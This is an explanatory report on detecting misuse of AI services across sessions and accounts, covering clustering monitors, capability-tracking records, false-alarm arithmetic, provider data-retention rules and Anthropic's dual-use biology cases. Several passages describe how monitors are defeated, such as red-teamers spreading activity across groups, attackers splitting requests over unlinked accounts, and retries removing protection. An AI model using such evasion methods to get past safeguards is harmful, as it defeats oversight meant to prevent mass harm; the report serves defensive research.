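Davis Brown, who led the buffer study, also led a project on misuse spread over many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link requests by their content, so the monitor doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor scores the request and its conversation for suspicion, from 0 to 1.
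2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing group. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The group stores the text and its score, and discards duplicates.
5. If the request is fairly suspicious, or the group's highest scores add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious texts. It then allows or refuses the request.

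The limit in the last step applies to a group's accumulated suspicion, not its size. A handful of moderately suspicious questions might trigger a review, but thousands of ordinary questions about a popular program wouldn't.

Grouping keeps the monitor fast. With M groups and embeddings of d numbers, the cost of a request is roughly

standard monitor + dM + M log M + q × (cost of a review)

where q is 1 if the language model reviews the request and 0 if it doesn't. The middle terms cover comparing the request with every group and sorting the results. If a million stored conversations formed 5,000 groups, the system would make 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor alone, and only the remainder had to wait for a review.

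For the test, Brown and colleagues hid 50 simulated cyberattack campaigns in ordinary traffic from coding and web assistants. They banned exercises like those in hacking competitions as a stand-in for real misuse. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
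|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better throughout, but its false alarms would be hard to accept in a public service. In one test stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations, a 1.47% false-alarm rate means refusing something in about 400 benign conversations. Detection could also come late. At the more sensitive setting, the paper's measure of time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, down from 37.2 with a standard monitor that caught fewer campaigns. If each step were an answered question, the user would have about two dozen answers before detection.

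Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They found that related activity could end up in several neighbouring groups, which delayed the review. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in a group's memory and caused false alarms. The final version checks a set of nearby groups and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious texts. The monitor also caught repeated attempts at more ordinary evasion, because testers reused variations of the same text under different accounts. Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem and that a hard-working attacker can still hide evidence.

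The method depends on related requests resembling one another. A colleague's start date and a department's payroll total have little in common as texts, yet together they reveal a salary. The method also groups unrelated people, such as students working on the same assignment. One student's request could then be refused partly because of what the others asked, and that refusal might reveal something about the others' requests, as with a shared record of database queries.

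### A running list of what a user has obtained

The buffer and the groups both depend on how suspicious each request looks. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead records what a user has obtained from the system, whatever reason the user gave. Experts first list capabilities and specify which ones each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's replies and marks which capabilities they supplied. Magnet adds these marks to the user's permanent record and flags the user when the record covers a set fraction of any attack's requirements.

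A list for working out a new colleague's salary might have three items: the payroll total before the colleague joined, the total afterwards, and the colleague's start date. If a user gets the March total in one session and the April total in another, their record goes from 1, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 0. Asking for the March total again changes nothing. With the limit at two-thirds, Magnet would flag the user after the second total and report two of the three components. Magnet is the closest of the published designs to query auditing, because it records what the user has learned. But a user who already knew the start date would have everything they needed by the time Magnet flagged them.

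Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors. One judged each session separately, and the other reduced a user's history to its 20 most suspicious messages, following Azarafrooz's design. They tested all three on 336 scenarios drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and from successful and unsuccessful attempts to get help with phishing or an improvised incendiary device.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were right | False alarms among benign scenarios |
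|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 44.6% | 96.2% | About 1.8% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | About 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95.5% | About 3.6% |

The paper doesn't report what share of Magnet's flags were correct or any false-alarm rates, but the published scores imply them. Those scores match exactly if half of the scenarios were attacks and Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of the 168 benign ones. On that assumption, Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compressed history did, which is weak evidence that Magnet is better.

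The two detectors differed more when histories were repetitive. When the history contained 25 copies of one session, the compressed detector's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up space in its memory. Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Isak and Dressman describe the token use as moderate and don't report any delay. A language model reads each session once, and the record is a short row of ones and zeros.

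Magnet can't detect an attack that nobody has put on the list. For hazardous knowledge, the list would have to break each danger into its components, so the list itself would be as sensitive as a well-chosen forget set. A payroll manager may collect all three items on the salary list in an ordinary week, and because Magnet ignores the user's reasons, the provider would need other information to clear them. The evaluation also assumes that each attacker uses a single account and doesn't adapt to the monitor.

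### What the studies count

These results can't be put into a single ranking, because the studies count different things.

| Design | What counts as a detection | What the study reports about false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer for each user | Labelling a harmful user as harmful | The share of flags that were wrong |
| Groups across accounts | Refusing at least one request in a campaign | The share of benign conversations with a refusal |
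| Magnet | Flagging an attack scenario | The combined score from which the table above derives a rate |

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) proposes a common test with about 6,200 transcripts. The test covers single conversations, so it can't measure how well a monitor links sessions, but its scoring could apply to linked sessions. It compares detection rates with false alarms capped at 10% of benign transcripts. It also checks when the first flag comes, and gives credit only if that flag falls within the "harm window". If an assistant opens a confidential salary file and later emails it to an outsider, the window runs from the assistant's first commitment to a harmful step until it sends the email.

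Most of the monitors caught 78% to 96% of the conversations in which a user pursued a harmful goal through several requests, but placed the first flag within the window in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag may be less of a mistake when the danger lies in what the user learns, because the provider can't take back an answer. But it rests on less evidence, so it is more likely to stop someone innocent.

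Pramod and colleagues also tested cases in which the assistant refused as soon as the harm became apparent. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The benchmark counts those flags as false alarms because nothing harmful followed. But a provider looking for people who keep trying might want to record such attempts, so whether the flags are errors depends on what the monitor is for.

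Judging the assistant's actions instead of the user's words did help detect attacks hidden in emails or web pages that the assistant read. A monitor that judged the conversation's content had an AUC of 0.52 on these attacks, close to guessing. When the same model judged the assistant's actions, the AUC rose to 0.985, with almost no loss on the other attacks. This is consistent with the use of replies in Magnet, though the Magnet study doesn't isolate the effect.

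The common test also makes it easier to compare how much computation monitors need. In a conversation of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads every message once processes 50,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation at each new message processes about 2.5 million. A monitor that reread months of stored requests this way would soon need an impractical amount of computation, which is a reason to use buffers, groups or short records.

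### Why most flagged accounts would be innocent

Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on how common attacks are, because a test set contains far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 20 of them malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of the malicious accounts and only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 18 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about 1.8% of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

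| Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Total accounts flagged | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 36,017 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10,018 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,018 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 118 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 28 | 64% |

The first row uses the false-alarm rate implied by Magnet's results. Catching all 20 malicious accounts instead of 18 would hardly change any row except the last. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference, but a test with 168 benign scenarios can't establish a rate as low as 0.1%, let alone 0.001%.

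The result also depends on what counts as malicious. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8% as a realistic share of malicious requests. If 8% of accounts were malicious, about 98.7% of the accounts the same monitor flagged would be malicious, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But that 8% covers every kind of misuse, and misuse in general is common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Presumably only a tiny fraction of people who break a company's rules are seeking help with mass harm, so a monitor that works well against ordinary misuse may still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags for mass harm.

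The calculation assumes a false-alarm rate for each account over the whole period. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless requests has about a 5% chance of at least one flag. For someone who sends 1,000, the chance is 63%. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on preventing people from copying a model, therefore tests heavy users separately. Its monitor flagged none of the simulated heavy users, but in the most demanding group, the 95th percentile of the suspicion scores was 0.57, just below the limit of 0.6.

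### Automatic blocks and human review

In the example, automatically closing every flagged account would shut out about 55 innocent users for each malicious one. Many of the innocent users would probably be researchers and students, whose questions most resemble the ones the monitor is meant to detect. But waiting for a person to decide could give a malicious user time to get the remaining answers.

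A provider can act at once with a measure that is easy to reverse, such as withholding one answer or sending requests on a sensitive subject to a weaker model, as Fable's filter already does. The rest of the account would be unaffected, so a mistake would inconvenience an innocent user but not shut them out. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a similar sequence, in which blocking a suspicious response triggers an automated review, then a human one when needed. Anthropic also combines automated systems with human review to enforce its rules.

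The false-alarm rate determines whether reviewers can keep up with the flagged cases. At half an hour per case, 1,018 cases would take one reviewer about 13 working weeks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the work would take that reviewer more than two years. Reviewers also need to see, in one place, the requests that led to a flag. Unlike a suspicion score, a statement that a user has obtained two of three listed components gives them something definite to check.

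Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they correctly clear 95% of the innocent accounts and confirm 90% of the malicious ones. About 50 innocent accounts and 16 malicious ones would remain, so three-quarters of the accounts that both the monitor and a reviewer judged malicious would be innocent. Before permanently closing an account, a provider would need more evidence, such as what the user says the work is for and whether an employer or university can confirm it.

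## What an audit across sessions would have to record

An auditor would need six kinds of record to judge whether someone can work out the new colleague's salary from the March and April payroll totals. A provider can observe only some of these records.

| Record | Payroll example | What a provider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The requests for the two totals, and the figures the system gave | Everything on its own service, if it keeps the text |
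| The ability each answer supplied | The March total is one of three pieces needed for the salary | Only an estimate |
| Who could combine the answers | Two accounts belong to one person, or to two people who share answers | Only links that leave traces on its service |
| The period | The requests for the totals came five weeks apart | As far back as its records go |
| Refusals and retries | The system withheld the April total and the user asked again | Everything, within accounts it can link |
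| Earlier knowledge | The user already knew the start date | Almost nothing |

### What each answer supplied

Besides the text of the conversation, a useful log should record which model replied, because Opus may have answered a request meant for Fable. If a classifier stopped a reply partway, the log should also show how much of it the user saw. It should include refusals, which can reveal information themselves, but keep them separate from answers so that three refused requests for the April total, for example, aren't counted as giving the user that total.

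A log of text doesn't show what ability an answer supplied, so a classifier or a language model has to estimate it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, using restricted programming tasks that each need several separate abilities. Five of their eight scoring methods distinguished requests for these abilities from ordinary requests very well, with an AUC of 0.969 to 0.989. Judging whether a small set of requests completed a task was much harder. A language model's AUC was 0.758, and catching every completed task meant a false-positive rate of 48.3%.

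The experimenters had a full list of the abilities each task needed, which nobody has for hazardous biology. Even a correct entry in the audit record doesn't show what the user learned, because the auditor has to count an ability as supplied once the answer goes out, and the answer may be wrong or the user may not understand it.

The user's prior knowledge is the hardest thing to record. A provider can make a cautious assumption, for example that every employee knows when a new colleague started. Anyone who has one payroll total then needs only one more answer to work out the colleague's salary, so the auditor has to treat many more people as close to learning it. A provider can also ask users about their training and employer. But in biology, the experts with the best reasons to ask are also missing the fewest facts, so this information can count both for and against the same person.

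### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some business customers use AI models under zero data retention, where the provider checks each prompt and reply and then discards them, so no text remains to compare with the next session. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that its classifiers can detect some attacks, such as espionage and extortion campaigns, only by looking at many requests together.

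The rule now covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching versions of Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30 days as a minimum. Anthropic already kept consumer conversations, so the change affected only organizations that had zero data retention.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

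These limits did not satisfy many customers. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. TokenKarma, a blog, quotes a report in The Verge that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of the practical problems. A company that lets another business hold its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts, and regulations may limit who can see legal advice or drug-safety reports.

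### Keeping the records with the customer

Anthropic's answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced in September 2026 after working on the design with more than 100 customers. The customer stores prompts and replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or those of the cloud company that hosts Claude, analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns of serious misuse. If they find one, the customer's security team gets a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. The team then investigates using its own records.

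EFS entered public beta in November, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their internal business applications. The classifiers still check that traffic as it arrives, but there is no stored text to audit across sessions.

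OpenAI has built a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed the system in August, gives much the same reason as Anthropic did and adds that people may coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. By default, OpenAI keeps API traffic logs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Approved customers have other options, and OpenAI can impose stricter terms on some of them.

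| Arrangement | Where prompts and replies are kept | Can the provider's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's EFS | In the customer's cloud account | No, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | No |
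| OpenAI's private retention | On OpenAI's systems, encrypted | No, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's safety retention, for investigating or preventing severe risks | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | Yes |

Customer-held records prevent much of the loss of privacy, because the provider's staff no longer need to see confidential text. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

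Sending alerts to the customer works well when an employee, or someone with an employee's stolen login, is misusing the system, because the customer wants to stop it. If the customer itself is misusing the model, this works badly because the alerts go to the people under suspicion. OpenAI partly addresses this by receiving the category and severity of each alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. But it can't check an alert against the text that triggered it unless the customer shares that text.

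Separate storage may also divide the evidence. If someone split their questions between two companies' accounts, neither company's reviewers could find the pattern. It would go unnoticed unless the provider's automated systems compared traffic from different customers.

### What a fixed window misses

The questioner keeps each answer after the provider deletes its copy. Someone who asks one payroll question a week for a year will have 52 answers, but a 30-day record will hold at most five of them. The results on query auditing and composition all include past answers regardless of age, because an old total is as useful for subtraction as a new one.

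Anthropic's exception for flagged text helps only if something looks suspicious within 30 days. Harmless-looking pieces are the least likely to trigger a flag, so the system would usually delete them on time. EFS may have a different window, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give its length.

A longer window would catch slower patterns, but it would put innocent users at greater risk. Nearly all the stored text belongs to them, and doubling the window doubles the amount a breach could expose. The monitor would also check more harmless requests from each user, which creates more chances for a false alarm.

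A provider could compromise by keeping the conversation text for 30 days and a short list of the abilities supplied, like Magnet's, for much longer. The list would expose less than a full conversation, though it would still be sensitive in medicine or law. After 30 days, reviewers would have no text to check entries against, so a mistake by the classifier could count against a user indefinitely.

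### Two situations that look the same

Even a permanent log wouldn't show who combines the answers. Sun and colleagues distinguish between a linkable group, which is a set of requests the provider can link to the same user, and an *access coalition*, which is whoever can bring a set of answers together. One coalition may use many linkable groups. The reverse also happens, as in a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) where one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

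Suppose one account asks for the March total and another asks for the April total. The accounts may belong to two analysts who have never met, or to one person who will subtract the first figure from the second to find a salary. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, the provider's records are identical, and any rule based on those records must treat the cases the same way. A rule that sometimes gives the two analysts their totals, which reveal the salary to neither of them, will therefore sometimes let the one person work it out.

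Sun and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if the provider also examines draft answers, compares requests by meaning or looks at the model's internal activity. All of these are calculated from the requests, so they too are identical in both situations. They can help the provider understand what each answer supplies, but finding out where the answers go requires information from another source.

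The proof covers the case in which nothing observable differs. In practice, a provider may be able to connect two accounts through shared payment details or unusual timing. The theory allows the provider to use every such clue and assumes only that some users can avoid leaving any.

### The cost in honest refusals

A provider that can't tell who will combine the answers can still refuse some requests, and Sun and colleagues worked out how many honest users it would have to turn away. Their imaginary defender has the complete history, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each request supplies, but doesn't know who shares answers. No monitor with less information can do better, so the limit applies to real systems too.

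The calculation uses *benign matches*, which are honest users' requests for an ability that a restricted task also needs. It assumes that the provider can't distinguish a malicious request from its benign matches, and that the malicious user follows a fixed plan with one attempt at each request. The lowest success rate the defender can guarantee is then

success rate = 1 − B/D, or 0 if B is larger than D

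B is the average number of benign matches the defender refuses while the plan is carried out. D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every restricted task. Each task adds to D the number of benign matches for whichever of its abilities has the fewest.

Suppose the restricted tasks are working out Dana's salary and working out Eli's, which depend on different totals. Dana's requires both the March and April totals for her department, so withholding either one protects it. Four honest users ask for the March total and ten ask for the April total, so the defender withholds March. There is also one malicious request for the March total, and the defender has to refuse all five requests to be sure. If protecting Eli's salary requires at least six honest refusals, D is 4 + 6 = 10.

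A defender willing to refuse only five honest requests on average can toss a coin once. If it lands heads, the defender withholds both chosen totals from everyone, which means refusing ten honest requests. If it lands tails, the defender withholds neither. The plan succeeds half the time, which matches the formula, 1 − 5/10 = 50%.

Refusing fewer requests for the March total wouldn't be more efficient. If the defender refused one of the five at random, it would stop the malicious user one time in five and turn away an honest user the other four times. That averages 0.8 honest users refused for a 20% chance of protecting Dana's salary, the same ratio as refusing all five requests, which turns away four honest users and protects her salary with certainty.

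The test set contains 91 tasks that need 365 abilities in total. With one benign match for each ability, the defender has to refuse one match per task, so D is 91 and full protection means refusing about 25% of the 365 matches. Sun and colleagues also collected 11,393 benign matches, 10 to 53 for each ability. With these, D is 1,998, so full protection means refusing 17.5% of the matches. If the defender can refuse only 1% of these matches, the formula gives a success rate of about 94%.

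These percentages apply only to benign matches, which may be a tiny part of a provider's traffic. If one honest request in 1,000 is a match, refusing 25% of matches affects one honest request in 4,000. But the same people would get most of those refusals, because the matches come from people who work or study in the field.

Some tasks can also be protected with far fewer refusals than others. Stopping the quarter of tasks that required the fewest refusals meant refusing only 2.23% of the matches. A provider could therefore concentrate on hazards that need at least one ability few honest users ask for. Hazards that need only ordinary coursework would be much harder to stop.

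The missing record makes a large difference. Sun and colleagues compared three defenders that knew exactly what each request supplied but kept different records of who had received the answers. The malicious users sent each request from a different account, and the provider couldn't link the accounts.

| How the defender adds up the answers | Malicious plans that succeeded | Benign matches refused |
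|---|---|---|
| One record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| A separate record for each linkable group | 100% | 0% |
| A record of who actually combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The defender with one shared record treated unrelated users as if they were colluding, as the cautious database auditor did. The defender with separate records never had all of a plan's requests in one place. Only the defender with the true record avoided both errors, and no provider has that record.

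The tasks were synthetic, and Sun and colleagues had to construct the sharing of answers themselves because public data don't show it. The percentages are therefore little evidence of how often anyone shares answers this way on a real service. Sun and colleagues also count a task as successful once the necessary answers have been released. That may be reasonable for code that someone can run, but it is less reasonable for laboratory work, which also takes skill.

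### When honest users are recognisable

The system refuses far fewer honest requests if honest users are easy to recognise. Suppose the same four payroll managers ask for departmental totals 50 times each, while a malicious request comes from a new account. The system can refuse the first request from every unfamiliar account and answer later ones. It then refuses each manager once, which is 4 of the 200 honest requests, or 2%, and also refuses the malicious request.

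When all the matches for an ability came from one stable, recognisable group, this kind of rule stopped every fixed plan on the test set while refusing about 0.8% of benign matches. When each honest user also appeared as a new account, the share of benign matches refused returned to 17.5%. Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. With 1% of matches refused, the median success rate was about 80%, so a partly recognisable set of users gave only modest protection.

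The favourable result also depends on the fixed plan, because allowing retries after a refusal removes most of the protection.

The provider therefore benefits from identifying honest users as well as malicious ones. In the payroll example, a list of the managers entitled to see departmental totals would be more useful than a better way to read everyone's questions. Real services can identify only some of their honest users. A university laboratory may use one account for years, but a student with a single question about an assignment looks like any other new user.

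### Verified identity, vetted access and the cost of a new account

Sun and colleagues suggest several sources of the missing information, including reputation, payment and reliable links between accounts. A provider can also limit what people can combine, for example by authorizing each user only for a particular purpose.

Verified identity helps an auditor link one person's accounts. If someone who asked for the March total must use the same identity to ask for the April total, the auditor can correctly combine the two answers. Verification doesn't stop two verified people from sharing answers, and it gives the provider another sensitive record, which connects private questions to a named person. Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce that privacy risk by letting users prove that they hold only one verified account without revealing their names.

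Vetted access schemes, such as the Life Sciences Verification Program, help providers recognise honest experts. Once a provider has approved a group of researchers, it can answer their sensitive questions and be stricter with everyone else, without turning away the people who most need the answers. The burden then falls on people who can't easily prove their credentials, such as independent scientists and students at small institutions. Vetted accounts are also more attractive to thieves, so the provider still needs to monitor them.

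If each new account requires a check that costs $20, an honest user pays once, while a malicious user who needs 50 unlinked accounts pays $1,000. That might deter an individual but not a well-funded group. Requiring something that is hard to buy in quantity, such as confirmation from an employer, would be a stronger barrier but would also exclude more honest users.

Bans have little lasting effect where people can easily get new identities. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was using accounts registered to new identities.

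### When detailed records don't settle intent

That platform was part of one of five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. In all five, people had used Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's investigators had much more evidence than a suspicion score. Depending on the case, they had draft grant applications, progress reports, the names of institutions, or thousands of messages one researcher sent over several weeks. Even so, Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

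The first case began when a classifier blocked help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but a military institute was to do the work. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

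The same work can serve either purpose, so more text wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter. Another application proposed identifying which viral genes disable a host's defences, with the stated aim of weakening the virus. Anthropic notes that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that function. The classifiers didn't block the work, and Claude drafted the whole application in about an hour.

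Users also control much of what goes into the record. In a case about redesigning toxins, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. A complete log of that conversation would still lack the details a reviewer most needed. The vagueness may have been innocent, since scientists often protect unpublished work.

The user may not know what the research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An auditor could correctly establish that such a researcher meant no harm and still miss the danger.

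Anthropic could act in some of these cases without resolving the question. It banned the accounts in both toxin cases because the researchers were using Claude from countries where it isn't available. That rule is much easier to apply than one about motives, but it wouldn't help with a similar project in a supported country.

Retained records helped Anthropic find work that deserved a closer look. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. The list was short enough to review, but the search covered institutions that Anthropic already had reason to watch. A search of all users would produce many more false alarms because misuse is rare among them.

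The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* presents the cases as welcome real evidence in a debate often based on hypotheticals, and calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity. The disruption is less reassuring because the banned operator returned. But the safeguards did limit the help some users got. The researcher who sent thousands of messages had to use Anthropic's weakest class of models, and Anthropic judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

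Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't be the only safeguard for dual-use biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities is through programs for trusted users. It also says providers will need information about accounts and institutions, and some data retention. The company has an interest in defending a retention rule that many customers disliked, but its cases support the argument because the text alone often left the purpose unclear, and the institution was part of what made the first case worrying.

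A payroll department similarly decides who needs the figures for their job, gives those people access and holds them responsible for how they use it, rather than trying to work out each manager's motives from their questions. For biology, an outside provider has to rely partly on a university, company or government to confirm what the work is for, so it has to decide which institutions to trust. A genuine letter from the military institute in the first case wouldn't have settled whether to trust the institute.
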